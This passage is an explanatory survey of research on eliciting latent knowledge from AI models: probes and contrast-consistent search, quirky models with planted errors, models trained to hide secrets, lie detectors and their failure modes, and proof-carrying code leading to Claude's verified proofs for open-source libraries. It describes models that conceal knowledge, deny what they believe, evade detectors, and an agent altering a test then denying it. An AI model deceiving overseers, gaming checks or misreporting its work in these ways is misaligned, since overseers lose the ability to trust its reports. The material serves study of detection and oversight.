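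### Where the problem came from

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next. The model might represent her thoughts in detail and still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also provide it. By this definition, what Alice is thinking may be inaccessible even though what she says is accessible.

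Training can require answers about her thoughts to sound plausible and consistent. A model could meet this requirement by giving the answer it predicts would most please the person training it, which may be simpler to learn than describing her thoughts. The human simulator is a more specific version of this strategy.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. A model trained on a few hundred days of observations could accurately predict the planets' positions many days ahead. People could check every predicted position against the sky, but that wouldn't teach them about gravity or let them judge whether the model answered questions about it correctly.

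Christiano had also asked what would make an overseer well informed enough for this not to matter. *Towards formalizing universality* defines a question-answering system as ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The term includes "ascription" because the overseer must be at least as well informed as the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. This avoids assuming that a computation has one true set of beliefs.

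If people with AI assistants were universal in this sense, no important information in a predictor would be hidden from them. According to the post, the prospects for debate seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. The vault examples assume the second, at least for teams with a limited budget.

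### Labels that come true under the wrong interpretation

Even a reporter that never models people could give misleading answers. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. After a theft, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is false under the usual interpretation, but true if "diamond" refers to the picture on the thief's screen.

Training a reporter on labels amounts to looking for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the labels true. Finding one is little evidence that it is the interpretation people meant, because such interpretations are easy to come by. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes them all true.

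A small example shows how many reporters can fit the same labels. Suppose the predictor's state consists of five switches, each on or off, which gives 32 possible states. If people label 20 of them "safe" or "stolen", the other 12 can be labeled in 2¹², or 4,096, ways, and each way gives a reporter that fits people's labels perfectly. One of these reporters might read the switch for "light from a diamond reaches the lens" instead of the one for "a diamond is on the pedestal". It would accurately report something the predictor represents, but not whether the diamond is there.

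Endless rules fit any finite set of examples, yet people and machines can still learn to recognise cats from photographs. They favour some rules over others, usually simpler ones, and the simpler rules often turn out to be right. So the number of rules that fit does not by itself seem to prevent a system from learning the intended one. But a preference for simplicity may not be enough for a large predictor, because the intended interpretation may not be the simplest one that fits.

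Another response is to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the internals of networks, so that it learns from the predictor's structure as well as from labels about the diamond. These researchers could probably find a single unit that represented the diamond, but their work is harder when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's state. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter could then easily make up the structure the researchers were looking for, and the researchers would still need a way to decide which interpretation was right.

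Philosophers of language study a similar question by imagining a radical interpreter, who knows all the facts needed to work out what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. *ELK Thought Dump* applies the idea to the reporter, but notes that a radical interpreter could know what is physically in the vault if necessary, while people training a reporter have no such data for the hard cases.

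### Whether there is anything to report

The problem assumes that the predictor knows something definite about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. They also say they can't specify precisely what the functions that translate correctly would do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". Until there is a definition, people judge whether a reporter has failed.

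This is reasonable for the examples in the report, because the failures are obvious. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people in this world see only the number of living cells in large blocks, and they explain what they see in terms of objects. Each kind of object is a particular pattern of cells, so there is a definite answer to whether one is at a given place at a given time, and the predictor's state contains that answer.

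Some questions have no such clear translation. Suppose that people believe miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the predictor's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present if the guests had caught flu from one another, but not if someone had poisoned them. This answer would be useful and fit how people use the word, even though miasma doesn't exist. They don't count either answer as a failure in such cases. They limit the problem to concrete questions with clear answers, and hope that these are enough to keep people safe.

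Once a perfect screen is in front of the vault's camera, the footage will be the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond. A predictor trained only on footage can predict it without representing whether the diamond is gone, so even a direct translator might have nothing to report about the diamond. It could still report the screen, because the screen affects the footage. Asking whether the camera shows what is really there is therefore safer than asking about the diamond.

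The predictor can also be wrong, and a direct translator would pass on its mistakes. The reporter's answer "the diamond is there" establishes that the diamond is there only if the answer matches what the predictor's state contains and that state is correct. Research on eliciting latent knowledge is almost entirely about the first condition. Accurate predictions support the second, at least for facts that affect the footage.

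### What easy cases leave open

Most safety proposals at some point infer that an answer is true because people accept it, and then look for ways to defend that inference. "Eliciting latent knowledge" starts from the inference itself. It states that a reporter can pass every check people apply and still be wrong where it matters, and it doesn't claim to offer a way to prevent this. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

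Some of the proposed solutions nevertheless reintroduce the assumption. The first strategy, training on easy cases and hoping for the best, relies on it explicitly, since the labels must determine what "yes" means in cases nobody can label. Better labels leave fewer such cases, but the strategy still needs the same assumption for those that remain.

Several prize entries tried to extrapolate from a series of increasingly careful judges. The reporter learns to imitate the first hundred judges in turn, in the hope that the series leads to the truth. But it could equally learn to imitate the thousandth judge, who is better than the first hundred and can still be fooled. Training in a simulated vault has a similar weakness. The labels can be perfect, because the programmers know where the simulated diamond is, but a reporter that translates honestly in the simulation may not do so in the real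 vault.

Penalties on complexity, time or inconsistency rely on a different premise, that the honest reporter receives the smallest penalty of any reporter that fits the labels. This premise is an improvement because it concerns two kinds of computation and doesn't require people to judge the hard cases. Researchers could test it in small models whose hidden facts they know, but they would still have to assume that it holds for larger predictors, where the counterexamples apply.

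If they had to act with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Since training rewards agreement with people, a reporter that raises an alarm when people see nothing wrong is probably doing more than imitating them. This approach assumes only that at least one reporter will notice each serious problem. But adding reporters increases false alarms. If 20 reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 1% of good plans, the rule will reject 18% of good plans. The approach also fails if all 20 are human simulators, because none of them will report a theft that people can't see.

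## Tests of methods for reading out what a model knows

Christiano and colleagues used theoretical arguments to work out how a reporter could fail. Since 2022, researchers have built simple reporters for real language models and measured how often the reporters are right.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and predicts something about the text, such as whether it is true. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

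p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

φ(x) stands for the activations on text x, θ for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", label each one true or false, and adjust θ and b until the probe's outputs fit the labels. They don't change the model. Since people supply the labels, researchers can't tell from a good fit whether the probe is closer to a direct translator or a human simulator.

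Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that a statement and its negation should get opposite answers:

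1. Take a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

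[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both possible answers were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe wasn't just repeating the model's output.

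Swapping the two answers to every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to distinguish true answers from false ones. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result, though they also describe how one could in principle make this distinction without labels.

### What else is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many rules other than truth also minimize the loss. If a rule h assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, then setting p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) makes both terms of the loss zero. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different rules therefore achieve zero loss.

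The proof shows only that these probes can exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each film, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

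In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered example questions incorrectly when the text was about a company and correctly otherwise. The prompt never gave her answer to the question being tested. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, for example, a probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" appears twice. But they expect other methods to have trouble identifying what the model itself knows, too. Representing what many different people believe can help a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would therefore not single out the model's own knowledge.

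### Planted errors

Another approach is to train a model to give wrong answers when the prompt contains a certain cue, then see whether a probe can recover the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems that name Bob, they accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so they label 23 + 14 = 47 as true.

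The main test trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. A probe that reproduced Bob's errors would have had an AUROC of about 0.53, and one that recovered everything the model knew would have reached about 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. It closed 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer.

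Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions, including unlabelled ones, even though it was designed to work without labels.

These results are encouraging because the probes had never seen Bob's questions, but the results depended partly on how the researchers planted the error. For most of the models, the researchers made a small adjustment to the weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69%, compared with 76% for the same models with the small adjustment.

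*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond in the vault into computer code. The vault is a list containing a diamond, and code for a protector and a robber then changes the list. Three checks measure the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks to report a diamond even if it is gone, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check.

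A detection method gets simple examples in which the checks are always right, and harder ones in which they may be wrong. It then has to tell real diamonds from fake ones when all three checks pass. Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure:

- stories in which an AI system must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors;
- an artificial text-editing task;
- computer programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

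Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond task. On the story task, the best method learned what tampering looks like from cases where the checks disagreed. It beat the baselines but fell well short of a classifier trained on the right answers, which was nearly perfect. No method made significant progress on the program task. Roger and colleagues consider the program task the closest to a problem developers will soon face and the diamond task the least realistic, so the methods did best where success is the weakest evidence that they would work in practice. The program task was also harder. The models struggled to predict even the test results, which the researchers think was the main reason for the low scores.

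### Models that keep secrets

More recent tests use models trained to conceal what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess each secret.

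In the most effective methods, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. These methods didn't require looking inside the model. They worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but much less often for the secret word. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two kinds of model on little except the secret. This skewed the activations towards the secret and made reading them look unrealistically effective for the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. A secret that a developer never meant to teach might leave even fainter traces.

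Another recent method comes closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one example, the oracle names the secret word "tree" and explains that the other model is trying to get the user to guess it. The researchers found that oracles could generalise well to tasks unlike those in their training, and that more varied training helped. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. An auditor would then learn only what a careful reader could work out from the text itself.

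*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that censor certain topics. Two techniques made three heavily censored models much more honest. Because the researchers didn't plant the censorship, this is better evidence about concealment in real products. But they could score the answers only because they knew the facts the models were censoring.

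### Detectors of lies

A model is commonly said to lie when it says something false that it believes to be false, so researchers have to know what the model believes to label a lie. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and dishonest replies, counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

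Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?*. They first used 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. They checked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning and, for some models, also in its behavior. One model, trained to believe that the user is a woman, chose feminine forms when translating into French, then denied knowing the user's gender.

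The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing earns 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the reply still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often scored lies higher than honest replies. But the researchers had set its alarm threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold did not suit the trained lies. Finding a better one would require labelled examples of such lies.

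The fourth detector, a language model that read the other model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that the score is partly due to their keeping only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They see a circularity in all such tests, because showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already catch.

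Probes can also pick up the wrong signal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A reply counted as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Most probes did well at first, but the character's instructions came before every false reply and never before a true one, so a probe could do well by detecting those instructions. The researchers then put both kinds of reply after the same instructions.

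They also tested whether the probes confused truth with obedience. A model might be asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies were "(13)", which is right but disobedient, and "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
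| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because its training included questions where the model had to disobey to tell the truth. Its score when the instructions were the same is more impressive, because the characters were not in its training data. But a probe that passes the known tests may still fail a new one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on obedience and the researchers' two other tests for false signals, yet scored 0.171 when the instructions were the same. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other false signals that nobody has identified.

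### Why the labels are in doubt

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve a goal by making someone believe something false.

An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the other players think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector may therefore catch this model but miss one that deceives strategically, or the reverse.

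A model may also treat a test as fiction. One test casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, such as snapping to attention. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it usually kept to that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie. This is a problem for any benchmark that infers a model's belief from its answers in another context, as Liars' Bench does.

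### From planted lies to real ones

Suppose a detector catches 475 of 500 planted lies. Its success rate on lies of that kind is then probably between 93% and 97%, and testing 50,000 would narrow the range to less than half a percentage point. But testing more planted lies wouldn't measure how well the detector catches lies that nobody planted. To estimate that, we have to assume that those lies resemble the planted ones in whatever the detector responds to. Experiments on debate have the same limit, because they use questions with known answers.

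Several kinds of evidence could support this premise. One is that a detector works on lies that other people planted by other methods. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* tests each probe on up to three kinds of lie that were missing from its training data. Most of the detectors failed a test of this sort when they were moved from prompted to trained lies. A second kind of evidence is that a detector still works after researchers have separated truth from everything that usually accompanies it, as in the test of obedience.

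Cases that nobody planted would be more direct evidence. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying AI agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a log shows that a coding agent altered a test and the agent then denies it, researchers know the denial is false, though they would still have to rule out confusion or a reflex as the explanation. They could also record a detector's verdicts on claims that later events will show to be true or false.

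None of these tests covers a model that has learned to avoid detection. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade a detector while another tries to catch them, but they haven't run one. Catching a determined team's models would be strong evidence that a detector works, but only on models no better at hiding than the ones that team could build.

Knowing why a detector works would also help. Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. As long as that is true, there is reason to expect a monitor that reads the reasoning to work on new cases. Expecting the same of probes would require a similar reason, such as an internal process that occurs whenever a model deceives, but nobody has established that such a process exists.

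The amount of this evidence a developer needs depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors can help auditors decide where to look, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. An earlier study reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. After Cooney and colleagues corrected a problem in how the study's code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

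Suppose auditors run such a probe on 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. It flags about 73 lies and 1,000 honest replies. The auditors could investigate all the flagged replies, and would find lies far more often than by picking replies at random. But the probe does not flag the other 27 lies or nearly 99,000 honest replies, and a safety argument that treats every unflagged reply as honest would be wrong about those 27.

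## Proof-carrying code: what the attached proof does and does not cover

Lie detectors are for cases where an overseer has to rely on what an AI system reports. If the system can attach a formal proof to its work, its honesty no longer matters. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea so that programs from unknown authors could run safely inside an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. A kernel can protect itself by checking everything a program does as it runs, but this slows the program down. With proof-carrying code, the program's author attaches a proof that it is safe, and the kernel checks the proof once.

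### From program to condition to proof

The host is the machine that will run the program, and the producer is whoever supplies it. The method has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for what programs may do, rules of logic that proofs may use, and a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it starts a program.
2. A condition generator turns the program into a logical condition. If the condition is true, the program can't break the rules.
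3. The producer proves the condition and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The host works out the condition again from the program it received and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
5. If the proof passes, the host can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. Each time the program reads memory, the generator adds the requirement that the address is readable, and at each branch it requires both routes to be safe. If VC is the result for the first instruction and Pre is the precondition, the producer has to prove

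∀ starting states s: Pre(s) ⇒ VC(s)

Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that stops before any forbidden access. They prove that a program with a valid proof never attempts such an access, so a real processor can run it safely without checking for one.

As a small example, suppose a program adds up the n numbers in an array, a[0] to a[n−1]:

1. Set i and the total to 0.
2. If i ≥ n, stop.
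3. Add a[i] to the total.
4. Add 1 to i and go back to step 2.

The policy allows the program to read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n. Because the program has a loop, the producer must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches step 2. Here i ≥ 0 is enough, and the condition has three parts:

- The invariant is true at the start: 0 ≥ 0.
- Every read is allowed: if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
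- The invariant is still true after each round: if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then i + 1 ≥ 0.

All three are easy to prove, and together they cover arrays of every length. If the programmer writes "if i > n, stop" by mistake, the second part becomes "if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i = n. With ten numbers, the program would read a[10], which is past the end. The producer can't prove the condition, so the host refuses the program. The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because a false or useless one would make some part of the condition unprovable.

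### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network packets an application should receive. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned loops, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand for a 175 MHz processor.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
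|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets sent to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Once the host had checked the proofs, the filters ran about ten times as fast as ones in the standard system of the time, which interpreted and checked each instruction as it ran. They were also about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their code. On a network carrying 1,000 packets a second, the fourth filter had saved enough time to make up for its proof check after 1.2 seconds compared with the standard system, and after 28 seconds compared with inserted checks.

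Necula and Lee's theorem prover took five to ten seconds to find a proof when it needed no help, thousands of times longer than checking one. Loops were harder, and for a 39-instruction checksum routine they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automating the proofs. They also warned that proofs could grow exponentially with the length of the program, though this hadn't happened in their examples.

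### What the host refuses and what it accepts

The host refuses any program that arrives without a valid proof, even if the program is safe. For example, a program might use exact arithmetic to search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n > 2, and read outside its array only if it finds any. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no such numbers exist, so the program never reads outside its array. But the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem appeared only in September 2026, so the host would have refused the program before then.

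No method can find a proof for every safe program, but the producer can often make the proof easy by adding a check, such as one that stops the program if an array index is out of bounds. The check slows the program slightly but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The host won't run a program that lacks a proof, but it doesn't have to assume that the program is unsafe.

Tampering with the program or its proof doesn't help an attacker much. If someone alters the program, the condition to be proved will usually change, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the condition stays the same, the altered program still obeys the policy. Altering the proof will either make it invalid or turn it into a proof of something else. An attacker could replace both, but the new program would need a valid proof of its own to pass the check. A digital signature gives much less protection because it shows only who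 supplied the program, and people can sign unsafe programs.

Unlike a debate judge, then, the host doesn't need a capable opponent to protect it from a dishonest producer.

Necula and Lee conclude that tampering is "either detected or harmless", but "harmless" means only that the code still satisfies the policy. Their packet-filter policy doesn't restrict which packets the filter accepts. Because the policy protects the kernel and not the application's user, an attacker could replace a filter with one that rejects every packet, attach a valid proof, and cut the application off from the network.

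### What the host still has to trust

Necula's 1997 follow-up, *Proof-Carrying Code*, says that the host has to trust only the soundness of its policy and the program that checks proofs. The checker for the packet filters was about five pages of C code, short enough for a suspicious user to rewrite. But the policy includes the rules, the precondition and the condition generator, which all depend on a description of the processor.

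A single false rule in the safety policy can let an unsafe program through. Suppose a program tests whether i + 8 ≤ n, where n is an array's length in bytes, and then reads eight bytes starting at position i. In ordinary arithmetic, if a non-negative i passes this test, the read stays inside the array. But a 64-bit register goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If i is 2⁶⁴ − 8, then i + 8 is 0, the test passes, and the program reads the eight bytes just before the array. If the policy used ordinary arithmetic, a producer could prove this program safe. Necula and Lee avoided the problem by defining addition the way the processor performs it.

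Mistakes elsewhere in the policy would be just as serious. If the generator left out the condition for writing to memory, a producer could attach a valid proof to a program that overwrites the kernel. The precondition for packet filters states that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so a filter may read the 64th without checking the packet's length. If the kernel passed a 40-byte packet to a filter with a valid proof, the filter could read someone else's data.

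The rules become harder to get right as the policy covers more. In *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, a Princeton report, Appel and Felten (2001) argued that Necula's specification was "too abstract", even though it described individual instructions and memory locations. It had rules about which addresses were readable but no explicit model of what made them readable.

The danger appears in programs that ask the host for more memory while running. In an early compiler by Necula, whether an address was readable depended on the current state of memory. Special J, a later system for Java programs, dropped this dependence to simplify proofs. As a result, an address that becomes readable at any time counts as having always been readable, with only the proof missing until then.

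Appel and Felten call Special J's policy consistent as written, so this was a trap for later designers and not an actual hole. They imagine someone adding two reasonable rules:

- A program may not exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable.
- The host guarantees that a program can obtain at least 100 words by asking.

The designer wants every program to request memory before it exits. But Special J's rules treat 100 words of memory as readable now because a program could obtain them later. A program that exits immediately, without requesting memory, therefore has a valid proof that it obeys the policy.

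If the policy's rules contradict each other, a producer could prove every program safe, including unsafe ones, because anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic. To prevent this, Appel and Felten define terms such as "readable" within a well-understood logic and then prove the policy's rules as theorems, so the host doesn't have to trust each rule individually. The host still has to trust the definitions, and the proof still depends on the real processor behaving as described.

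### Where people find bugs in verified software

Studies of verified software have mostly found bugs in the parts the proofs assumed were correct. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and none were in the protocols the designers had proved correct.

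Xuejun Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2011, when they tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose core has a proof that the compiled program does what the source code specifies. Some of the bugs they found in CompCert were in an unproved part that processes the source code. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The researchers found no errors in the proved parts.

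Descriptions of processors can also contain mistakes. Researchers who recently verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, found 11 bugs in its code. They also found a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that their proof relied on, and another in the tool that translated this description into Lean.

Even a correct program needs other software to run it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on many generated inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the code that runs Lean programs, not in the verified library.

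In these cases, bugs were rare or absent where the proofs applied, which is encouraging for proofs. But an attacker can look for weaknesses in anything the proofs don't cover, including the hardware.

Necula and Lee left the pipeline, cache (a small, fast memory), timing and interrupts out of their description of the processor because they considered these irrelevant to their intended tasks. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits such details. When a program tests whether an index is inside an array, the processor may guess the result and begin the read before the test finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the value. But the read has already left a trace in the cache, and an attacker can work out the value by timing later reads.

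On such a processor, even a program proved never to read past the end of an array, like the array loop, can briefly do so. One early demonstration of an attack used Linux's successor to the standard packet filters that Necula and Lee had competed against. The Linux kernel checks these filter programs before running them, but the attack still read kernel memory. Although that check is not a formal proof, a proof based on the same simplified picture of the processor would not have stopped the attack either.

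In another attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. A program that is allowed only to read can therefore alter data it has no permission to write. Proofs about the simplified processor are still correct despite both attacks, but the real processor does things that the simplified one can't.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

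Until recently, most software went unverified because proofs took too much work to produce. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks.

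The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are about 10²⁴¹ different inputs of just 100 bytes. The researchers turned the existing tests into formal statements about the compiled programs, and Claude proved them for 239 tests. Each proof establishes that:

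In the modelled environment, the test program exits normally on every input shorter than 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code. The table shows what one of these proofs covers and what it leaves out.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| One test program and the library code it runs | Library functions that the test never uses |
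| Inputs under 64 MB | Longer inputs |
| A program with a single thread | Errors that arise when several threads run at once |
| The program compiled for RISC-V | The same library compiled for another processor |
| Linux as modelled, with a fixed amount of memory | Differences between real Linux and the model |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion catches |

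A decompression library could therefore return the wrong file every time and still have a valid proof. Where Claude fixed bugs before completing the proof, the proof applies to the repaired version, not the one people may already have installed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its format, which is a stronger result than proving that it never crashes.

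The proofs are far too long for people to review. According to OpenNET, they total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. A small program, the kernel of the proof system Rocq, checks them instead. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one and the model can try again. As with Necula and Lee's untrusted producer, the host needs no assurance that Claude is honest, or even competent.

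The overseer still has to trust the formal statements and the model of RISC-V and Linux. Basing the statements on existing fuzz tests helps, because Claude didn't get to choose a property that was easy to prove. Anthropic is also publishing some of the trusted components so that others can inspect them.

Because the proofs concern compiled programs, nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled code for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Leip reports what the team believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but considerably harder to model, so extending proofs to more real machines also means trusting a more complicated description of the processor.

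### Theorems in Lean

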